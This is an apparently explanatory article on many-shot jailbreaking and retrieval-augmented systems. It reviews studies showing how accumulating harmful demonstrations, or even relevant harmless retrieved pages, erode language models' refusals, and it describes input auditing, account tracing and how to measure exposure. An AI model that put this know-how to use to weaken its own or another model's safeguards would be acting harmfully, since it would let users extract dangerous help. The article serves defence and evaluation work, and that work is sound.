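# Auditing retrieved text for harmful in-context examples and tracking the accounts that submit them

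## How examples in a model's input change what it does

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting what should follow the text it has received. If that text contains examples, such as questions with answers or reviews with labels, the model tends to continue in the same manner. People who build products on these models rely on this tendency. But if the input contains enough examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, a model that normally refuses such requests may comply too. The examples can come from the user or from a document that a search system retrieved for the user. Companies that offer language models therefore inspect the model's input, check its output, and trace repeated attempts to exploit this tendency to the accounts behind them.

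### Tokens and the context window

Models read text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens are about 75 words.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, separate from the data the model learned from in training. The window has to hold the developer's instructions, each earlier turn of the conversation, uploaded files, passages from a search, and the reply itself. The assembled input is everything in the window that the model reads before it starts to answer.

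OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that at the start of 2023 a window still held only about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Windows of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens followed, and then Google's Gemini reached a million, which Google's *Long context* equates with eight average-length English novels. A million tokens is now ordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows a million for every model in the company's autumn 2026 range, down to Claude Haiku 5.5, whose input prices start at ten cents per million tokens.

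If a question and its answer run to 150 words, or 200 tokens, about twenty such pairs fit in a 4,000-token window and about five thousand fit in a million-token window.

### Learning from examples

In-context learning is when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Without the examples, the model behaves as it did before. Each example is called a shot and is usually a question with its answer.

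OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, gives a harmless example in which a developer wants a model to label product reviews and supplies three that are already labeled. The label is Positive for a customer delighted with the sound of some headphones, Neutral for one who finds the battery acceptable but the ear pads cheap, and Negative for one who swears never to buy from the company again. Given a fourth review, the model should answer with only one of those three words, even though nobody has retrained it.

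The guide's instructions also list the permitted labels, so the model doesn't depend on the examples alone. If the instructions were deleted and the three words replaced with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, only the examples would show what each number means. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses much larger tests of this kind, including one with 77 types of query from online-banking customers and another with 151 types of request.

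Researchers are less sure why models can do this. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that the ability comes from training on documents that are coherent over long stretches. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer what each one is about, and when given a list of examples, it infers the concept they share. They reproduced the effect on a small artificial dataset, which supports the idea but doesn't prove that commercial models work the same way. If they are right, a model treats a long run of dialogues in which an assistant answers everything as evidence of what sort of assistant appears in the document, and continues accordingly.

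In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the context window typically held 10 to 100 examples, and larger models gained more from them. Longer windows later made room for hundreds and then thousands of examples, often with substantial further gains. Given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and some 400 pairs of sentences, Google's Gemini learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person working from the same materials. But *Refract ICL* (2025) reports that models with smaller windows got worse past a certain number of examples, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

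A harmful demonstration is a shot in which an assistant does something the real model has learned to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the input with these shots so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Anil et al. (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the effect was still growing at hundreds of shots. Anthropic regards the attack as a special case of in-context learning, and a developer cannot simply switch that ability off, because the product-review example relies on it too. The company notes that a short context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would then lose the other uses of long inputs.

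### How retrieved text gets into the input

Users and developers do not type everything a model reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Developers took it up when windows were small, and they still use it to give a model private material that it never saw in training. The version that OpenAI hosts, as OpenAI's *Retrieval* documents it, works like this:

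1. The system splits each file into chunks, by default 800 tokens long, with each chunk repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before.
2. It converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together, and adds it to an index.
3. When a question comes in, the system compares it with the index and ranks the chunks by closeness. A question about when "we" went to the moon turns up a sentence on the first lunar landing, although the two have no words in common.
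4. The search returns the best matches, ten by default and fifty at most. The developer can restrict it to files with certain attributes, such as a date range, or set a minimum relevance score.
5. The developer's program puts the matching chunks together with the original question and sends both to the model.

With OpenAI's *File search*, the model triggers a search when a question seems to call for one, so the person asking may not know a search took place.

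These settings limit how many examples one search can deliver. Ten chunks of 800 tokens make 8,000 tokens, enough for about forty of the 200-token pairs above, or fewer if neighbouring chunks overlap. The maximum settings, fifty chunks of 4,096 tokens, allow more than 200,000 tokens. A single file in the searched store can hold five million tokens, several times what any of these models can read at once. OpenAI warns that search results may include a file's content for a short period after the file is deleted.

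In some systems, the developer keeps a pool of solved cases, and a retriever picks the ones closest to each new question instead of showing the model the same examples every time. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested this on six classification tasks, mainly with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The best retriever raised average accuracy by about three percentage points. Retrieval also made the model somewhat more robust when the researchers tampered with the question, but slightly less robust when they tampered with the examples. They concluded that the model sometimes relied too heavily on the retrieved examples.

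That last difference was only a couple of percentage points, and one of the three attacks on the examples did less damage with a retriever than without. Two other results matter more to a defender. The model lost about 90% of its accuracy when an attack swapped the examples' labels, whether or not the examples were retrieved. It lost only about 5% of it when half the pool was replaced with irrelevant examples. The tasks had nothing to do with harmful requests and the model is old, but the results suggest that a few relevant bad examples deserve more attention than many irrelevant ones.

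### Why training and instructions leave a gap

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices, describes two usual methods. In one, people or another AI system rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the appropriate ones. In the other, developers train the model on a curated set of good responses. The result is a strong tendency in the model's weights, not a rule that separate software enforces.

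Developers also write system instructions that set out how the model should behave, and can use them to tell it to ignore requests to cause harm. OpenAI's models give a developer's messages priority over a user's, and OpenAI compares the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language.

A programming language enforces the difference between a function and its arguments, but a language model receives instructions, conversation and retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that the model processes them all through the same attention mechanism, which sets how much each token influences the rest. Developers can mark off a document with tags or headings, and this helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such markers and role labels create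 no hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that when trusted and untrusted text share one internal representation, no mechanism within that shared processing can guarantee that decisions such as refusals stay the same if someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning. They compare this to a buffer overflow, an attack in which a program's data runs as code because both sit in the same memory. The theorem rules out perfect protection but still allows useful protection, and it doesn't apply to designs that move the decision outside the model. It covers changes to a text's form, whereas a harmful demonstration works through its content. Its premise still applies to such demonstrations, because retrieved text enters the same computation that produces a refusal.

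Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data might not protect a model from harmful demonstrations, because these can show an assistant behaving badly without containing any instructions. The model could ignore every command in a document and still imitate the behavior.

### Three routes, and who is at fault

The simplest route is for a user to type or paste the harmful demonstrations into the conversation, or send them through an API, the interface other programs use to call a model. The user put the request together and sent it from their own account, so the user is at fault. A few people have good reasons to do this, though, and the UK government asks companies to take care not to restrict legitimate safety researchers who are examining how a model behaves.

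Users can also upload the demonstrations as files, which the system either places whole in the context window or splits and searches as above. The user is still usually at fault, but this inference is weaker because people upload things they have not read, such as a year of exported chat logs or a folder from a colleague. A content moderator might also upload harmful dialogues to have them classified. The upload record shows who submitted the file, but not who wrote it or whether the submitter knew what was inside.

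In the third route, someone who never talks to the model plants the demonstrations in a store that other people search, such as a company wiki, a support forum or public web pages. A user's ordinary question then pulls them into the model's input. The person who planted them is at fault, and the user is innocent and may never see the passage. Whoever runs the store also has some responsibility, because they decide who can add to it and what the index accepts.

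In this last case, a system that checked only whose request contained the demonstrations would wrongly identify the victim as their source. Enforcement therefore depends on knowing who submitted each document, which the store has to record at the time of submission. In OpenAI's version, a developer could record this in the file's attributes, since each file can have up to sixteen.

### Where the countermeasures sit

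Input analysis looks for harmful demonstrations before the model answers. It can run when a file enters the store, when a search returns a passage, or on the assembled input just before the model reads it. Next, the model or a separate check can refuse the request; an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* mentions safety classifiers that can do this for that model. Response filtering then checks what the model has written and withholds harmful text from the user. OpenAI announced automated checks for this purpose with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Outside this pipeline, the operator can suspend an account that keeps submitting harmful demonstrations, often after milder steps such as a warning or a rate limit. The account holder should have a way to appeal.

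## Measuring how refusals weaken as harmful examples accumulate

How much protection a model needs depends on how many harmful demonstrations it takes to weaken its refusals. Earlier researchers tested a handful of demonstrations in short context windows. Anil et al. (2024), at Anthropic, tested up to 256, and later researchers have built on their design.

### The first measurements

The team tested five models of the time: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral's small open model, Mistral 7B. Most experiments used Claude 2.0.

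The experiments used three tasks. The first consisted of requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories. The second used yes-or-no questions to test whether a model claims traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. The third used harmless questions to test whether the model would reply with an insult. For the policy-breaking requests, a copy of Claude 2.0 judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it was about 98% accurate on 2,000 human-labeled answers.

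Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to the policy-breaking requests at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
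| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Every rate in the original table is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.4% is probably a single answer. The longest of these inputs were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising.

Anthropic sums up the results on Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. The table supports that summary, but a consistent effect doesn't mean the attack always worked. At 205 shots, the model still refused most of the violent or hateful requests. Insults took fewer examples, with about eight shots producing an insulting reply more than half the time and 256 producing one more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the bad answer almost every time after about 128 examples.

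### The power law

A success rate can miss changes in a model's behavior when the attack rarely works. If a model refuses every request at four shots and again at eight, the rate is zero both times, even if the model has moved closer to complying. So the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to harmful answers written in advance.

They reported this as a negative log-probability, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in 10,000 gives 9.2, one in 100 gives 4.6, and certainty gives 0. Averaged over many requests, the measure followed a power law:

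expected −log P(harmful answer, given n shots) = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- C is the height of the curve above its floor when there is one shot.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n divides the part above the floor by 2^α.
- K is the floor, the value that the curve approaches as n grows without limit.

If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's height, which the researchers call the intercept, and α sets its slope. The intercept is the value at one shot, since the formula gives infinity at zero shots, but the researchers treat it as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples. A modified version that stays finite at zero fitted some of their data better.

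The exponent matters more than the intercept, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Let K be 0 and α be 0.5, and suppose the model starts to comply when the measure drops to 2. If C is 20, the curve is 20 divided by the square root of n, and it reaches 2 at 100 shots. If safety training doubles C to 40, the curve reaches 2 at 400 shots, which is only four times as many.

At 200 tokens a shot, the attack has grown from 20,000 tokens to 80,000, which is still less than a tenth of a million-token window. That window fits 5,000 shots, so training would have to raise C from 20 to more than 141 to make the attack too long for it. Halving α to 0.25 and leaving C at 20 would lengthen the attack even more, to 10,000 shots, or two million tokens.

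Anthropic describes a unit rise in the intercept as an exponential increase in the shots needed. This is consistent with a factor of four, though it sounds more reassuring. The intercept on the graph is the logarithm of C, so raising it by one unit multiplies C by about 2.7 and, when α is 0.5, multiplies the shots needed by about 7.4.

The researchers found the same kind of curve on tasks unrelated to safety. They tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six datasets, including trivia and common-sense questions, and its performance also improved with more examples along power laws. They then analyzed a toy model in which one part of the network averages a signal from every example. As the number of examples n grows, the expected gap between that average and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They didn't check whether real models work this way, but the shared curve supports treating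 the attack as ordinary in-context learning.

### Larger models

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer shots and had larger exponents on many tasks. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning in general, which helps them pick up both good and bad patterns faster.

This didn't hold everywhere. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an older family of models fitted a law in which size changed the intercept but not the exponent. That law did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. A company that moves to a larger model should therefore measure again, because it can't predict the new curve from the old model's curve or from a general rule about size.

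### What safety training changes

The researchers tracked the curve while Claude models went through the two usual kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from rewards. Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start. Neither reduced the exponent. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text and the later graphs have it rising.)

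They then trained models specifically against the attack, using good answers to inputs with up to ten shots, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely moved. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of input gave the same result on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Anthropic wrote that this training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why training would change one number and not the other. It builds on the idea from Xie and colleagues that a model infers what sort of document it is reading. In this account, a model starts with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each kind of behavior is, and updates it with every example. Safety training lowers the prior for harmful behavior but leaves the model's knowledge of that behavior in place, so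 each example counts for as much as before.

Suppose the odds against a harmful pattern start at a million to one and each example halves them. After 20 examples, the odds are about even. If training makes the starting odds a thousand times longer, the model is far safer with no examples, but the odds still become about even after about 30 examples, only ten more than before.

Arora and colleagues fitted their curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples both versions became equally likely to behave unsafely. The researchers suggest that instruction training may be too small compared with pretraining. Among the small models they trained from scratch, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behavior stopped coming back.

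This explanation fits the evidence, but others do too. Across seven models with one billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve had almost the same average error as three rivals, including Anthropic's power law. The paper doesn't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. In one of its experiments, a training method that contrasts good answers with bad ones changed more of the small models' knowledge than plain fine-tuning did, which also complicates this explanation.

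There is also direct evidence that training can flatten the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a good answer. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study. The curve became much flatter on all four test sets, and on some it stopped falling. With 48 insulting demonstrations in the input, the original model gave an acceptable reply 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, and the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of acceptable replies rose from about 55% to 98%.

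The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples. But in long ordinary conversations, AI judges comparing the two models' replies side by side preferred the original's by more than two to one.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the result to the variety of attack layouts in their training set, without which the model did not generalize beyond what it had seen. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and inputs of at most 8,192 tokens. They project that on one of the test sets, the retrained model would start giving harmful answers at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They put this beyond the model's context window, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on inputs four times that long. So their method may only delay harmful answers, as Anthropic's did, although for longer.

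### Demonstrations as a kind of fine-tuning

The Bayesian account describes a model's behavior from the outside. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, at the last token of a harmful request. To visualize these, they reduced them to two dimensions chosen to separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones.

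When one harmful demonstration preceded the request, the request was grouped with the harmful ones, where the model refuses. It moved steadily toward the harmless group with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and was entirely on the harmless side with 16, although its wording had not changed.

Chen and colleagues explain this drift as implicit fine-tuning. In real fine-tuning, a developer adjusts the weights a little after each example, in the direction that makes the example's answer more likely. They argue that reading the examples has a similar effect for the length of one input. Their central formula is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the effect of a small change as a straight line and drops the rest:

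change in activation ≈ −(η/N) × the sum, over N demonstrations, of (∇Z × ∇L)

Here Z is the activation for the harmful request, L is the model's error in predicting a demonstration's harmful answer, ∇ denotes how each changes with the weights, and η is the step size.

The paper derives what would follow if demonstrations acted like fine-tuning. The derivation starts by defining the new activation as the one that a fine-tuning step would produce, so it doesn't establish that the two processes are equivalent, although the paper presents it as a proof. To support that equivalence, the paper relies on earlier theoretical work about how these networks process examples.

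The formula also doesn't explain why more demonstrations have more effect, which was the authors' aim. Because it divides by N, it gives the average push of the demonstrations, not their total. If all of them pushed equally, sixteen would move the activation as far as one. The growth would have to come from something else, such as a step size that increases with N. The formula is also a straight-line approximation, which is reliable only for small steps, but the drift they observed was large enough to move a request from one group to the other.

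The drift is still useful because it shows something changing well before 256 shots. But the evidence comes from two small models and a two-dimensional picture, and the activations could shift as refusals decline without causing the decline. The paper acknowledges that its approximation doesn't capture every detail of the architecture or of a model's safety training. It uses the idea to design a defense that adds a safe example to the input, which is one of several possible responses when an input is flagged.

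### Success rates on newer models

The same paper has more recent figures for models with no added defense. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 10.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.5% against Qwen2.5-7B and 63.5% against Llama-3.1-8B. On AdvBench, a second set, the rates were 10.1%, 10.2%, 43.5% and 74.8% in the same order. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

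The results table and the discussion of longer attacks disagree about how many shots produced some of these numbers. The table lists them all at 32 shots. In the discussion, 63.5% is Llama's peak, at 64 shots, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at the top of a range that ends at 256. The safest reading is that the two small models reached these rates somewhere between 32 and 256 shots.

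For GPT-4o, 32 shots is a plausible figure, because Chen and colleagues report that its inputs averaged only 2,649 tokens, or about 80 per shot. That average is about 2% of its 128,000-token window, and less than 4% of the length that Anthropic reached with Claude 2.0. The 10% rate therefore comes from a short test, and the rate at full length could be quite different. Two other models were tested at 256 shots, where the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China.

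These results suggest that large commercial models resist the attack much better than small open ones. But one success in ten is still a lot for a service with millions of users, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI and Google have also replaced both models with newer generations, so an operator should measure the model it runs.

### How to measure a model's exposure

In the Claude 2.0 table, at most three of 256 answers in any category were harmful at eight shots, so a test that stopped there could have made the model seem safe. At 128 shots, the rate was between 29% and 65%. A defender needs to measure how the rate changes from a few examples up to the longest input the product accepts.

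The curve may not be smooth, either. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In many of their tests, attack success peaked between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. The early peak appeared when the input also carried instructions hostile to the model's safety rules. With an ordinary instruction, success mainly changed by rising near the maximum length. Meta had already reported that fine-tuning made one of these models, Llama 3.1, more resistant to many-shot attacks.

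A tester who stopped in the dip would have concluded that more examples make a model safer. The final rise is also easy to miss, because models often perform badly near the end of their context windows and researchers may discard those results. Arora and colleagues, for example, fitted their curves to only the first 90% of each window. That is reasonable in a study of learning, but an operator can't ignore the last 10% unless the product blocks inputs of that length.

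Kim and colleagues also separated the number of examples from the length of the input by filling the same window with examples of different sizes. Attack success correlated much more closely with length than with the number of examples. They found that even harmless text could weaken refusals, which matters for retrieved documents. A defender should therefore record both the number of examples and the input length, because a limit on the count could miss a few very long examples.

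Kim and colleagues kept only the test requests that several models had refused when no examples were present, which left 50 clearly harmful ones. This removes ambiguous requests that a model might answer even without examples, but 50 is a small sample. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 256 requests, the limit is about 1%.

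If a model's provider reveals log-probabilities, auditors can use them to detect a trend before any attack succeeds. Many commercial services don't reveal them, which kept Anthropic from including Google's models in its comparison. Fitting a formula to a short test and extrapolating is a poor substitute for running a long test. The Bayesian law extrapolated best in the small artificial models of Arora and colleagues, but it may not predict a late rise like the one in Llama and Qwen.

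The measured success rate can depend more on how answers are judged than on anything else. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program searched the answers for keywords, and 2.7% when a language model scored the same attack using written instructions. When 100 answers were sampled for each unchanged request, every request succeeded at least once by the keyword method, and half did by the language model's scoring.

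Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success explicitly, check the judge's accuracy, give every attack the same number of attempts, and report how failures add up over repeated attempts. For a many-shot test, that means using the same judge and number of attempts at every prompt length, because a change in either could be mistaken for a change in the model.

This test doesn't have to be expensive. Repeatedly doubling the number of shots from 4 to 4,096 gives eleven points on the curve, and at 200 tokens a shot the longest input is about 820,000 tokens. With 256 requests at each point, the test would use about 420 million input tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million, that would cost about $420, not counting the answers, the judge and any repeated attempts. The longest inputs, which a short test leaves out, would account for half of that amount.

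## Measuring what retrieved documents do to a model's safety

In the experiments so far, researchers put harmful demonstrations directly into the input. In a product with retrieval, a search supplies much of the model's input, and most of the retrieved text has nothing to do with jailbreaking. This text could still make a model less safe in three ways. It could contain harmful demonstrations, for example in saved chats. It could contain the answer to a harmful question, as an encyclopedia article about a weapon might. Or it could be harmless and still make the model more likely to answer harmful questions.

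The difference matters to an auditor because a good enough filter could detect demonstrations and dangerous facts, but it would have nothing to detect in harmless text.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, a standard keyword search picked the five best matches from about 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia, and they told each model to answer only from those. Nobody had planted anything in the articles. The guard model Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

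Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved documents. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread from seven of 16 risk categories to all 16. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

The obvious explanation is that the search found harmful articles, but only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows how often four of the models gave unsafe answers, depending on what the search had returned:

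| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document | Share of unsafe answers that came from safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 63.6% |

As the last column shows, Llama-3-8B produced 81.8% of its unsafe answers from safe documents, because safe sets made up nearly 95% of what the search returned. An unsafe set was still four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer. On these figures, a perfect document filter would have lowered the model's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. The share from safe documents depends on the store, though. If a fifth of searches had returned an unsafe set, safe and unsafe sets would have produced about equal numbers of unsafe answers.

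An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found that models sometimes used a document's information for a new purpose. One model used a document on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarizing sources is too different from the situations in safety training for that training to be effective. A single document was enough to change a model's behavior, and more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

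The share of safe documents may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers counted a document as unsafe only when two AI judges agreed. Gemma-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were exceptions among the models, since their safety hardly changed. For Gemma-7B, this was mainly because it was bad at using documents, and it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the eleven models on those harmless questions, so a model can use documents well without losing much safety.

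### When the document contains the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using search. They tested 346 harmful questions, balanced across 20 types of harm, under four conditions each: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing at least part of the answer, with related articles that did not contain it, and with random harmless articles.

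They tested five open models with seven to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy in the next table is the share of replies that contained the dangerous information the question asked for, so a lower number is safer:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
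| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article containing the answer made every model much more dangerous. Related articles that didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy for three of the models and raised it slightly for Phi and Qwen, by about eight and five answers out of 346, respectively.

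The models that used documents better on harmless questions tended to give fewer dangerous answers (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. Phi was the best on harmless questions and the least likely to pass on a dangerous answer. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but like the Claude result, this suggests that a model doesn't have to be bad at retrieval to be safe.

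### Accuracy, harm and refusal

Accuracy measures whether a reply matches the answer in one particular article, so it can miss harm when a model offers a different dangerous method from its own knowledge. It can also overstate harm, since some accurate replies only describe historical events.

For this reason, Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three guard models vote on whether each reply was harmful. By this measure, Qwen was clearly more harmful with related articles than with no documents, and Phi was slightly more harmful. The other three models stayed near their starting level or fell below it. In one example, a model without documents refused to answer a question about chemical weapons. Given related articles, it replied that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one from its own knowledge.

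Refusal is a third measure, and the reason for it matters. Models given random articles often declined only because the documents lacked the information. Phi refused a question about causing fatal car accidents on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but with random ones it replied only that the articles were about gardening and didn't cover the subject. The second reply is also harmless, but it offers little protection if the next search finds an article that does cover the subject.

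The guard models often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 between ShieldGemma and each of them. The general pattern across the four conditions was the same whichever judge the researchers used. But ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the replies to questions about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%, so an auditor who tested a bank's assistant with ShieldGemma would have missed nearly all the replies that WildGuard flagged.

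Two people also checked samples of the other labels, which Claude models had assigned. They agreed with about 95% of the accuracy labels but only about 85% of the labels giving the reason for a refusal. When they disagreed with a refusal label, it was usually because they thought the response had answered the question.

### Warnings that make models less safe

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, looked more closely at harmless pages on harmful subjects. They matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests and rated each page on a scale from strongly opposing the requested behavior to directly helping with it. They then had eight open models fetch a page and answer the request, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

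The average score was 1.80 with no page and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. Pages that warned or argued against the behavior also raised the score, to 2.25, while off-topic pages gave 1.72. In one case, a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens, which no sensible filter would remove, led a Qwen model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. The researchers think a relevant page brings out what the model already knows about the subject. When they masked the topic's keywords in such pages, models went back to refusing.

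This seems to contradict RAG-Safety-Bench, in which related articles had little effect on most models. But four of these eight models were versions of Qwen2.5, the family most affected by related articles in that benchmark. Warning pages raised the score by an average of 0.7 points for the Qwen models and 0.2 for the other four. Harmless related text had no reliable effect on Llama-3.1-8B in either study. Among closed models, the increase was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

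The choice of questions may explain why An and colleagues found a larger effect in an earlier Llama model. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out requests for legal, medical and financial advice and requests to write harmful content. A model can answer these unsafely without finding any dangerous fact. An and colleagues included several such categories.

The average score also depended on when the model fetched the page. It was 2.66 when a model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page in an earlier turn. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it.

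### Whether length alone weakens safety

In RAG-Safety-Bench, random articles produced the safest behavior of all. This conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues, which suggest that length alone is enough to weaken refusals. If it were, random articles should weaken them too.

That result doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, whose inputs reached 128,000 tokens. RAG-Safety-Bench supplied at most three articles of 12,000 characters each, or roughly 9,000 tokens. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also changed the instructions between conditions, telling models without documents to use their own knowledge and models with documents to use only the documents. A model that follows the second instruction can't answer a question about explosives from an article about birds, even if its safety training is weak.

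Tests with longer contexts give mixed results. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a series of steps). GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. At that length, Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean it completed more harmful ones.

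The most direct test of whether retrieved text affects safety through its content or its length comes from agents that search a memory of past tasks when they get a new one. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled such memories with records of harmless tasks and gave the agent the three most relevant records at each step. GPT-4o's attack success rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with the records, but only to 38% with extra system instructions of the same length. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 48% to 64% with the records and to 49% with the extra instructions. In these tests, almost all of the increase came from the content of the records rather than the added length.

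By contrast, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that agents refused less once they could search Wikipedia or the web. Deeper or more accurate searches made little difference, so they argue that the effect is largely independent of what the search retrieves. However, those searches still return text about the subject of the request. Nawal and colleagues' off-topic pages are a better test of whether the subject makes a difference, and they had no such effect.

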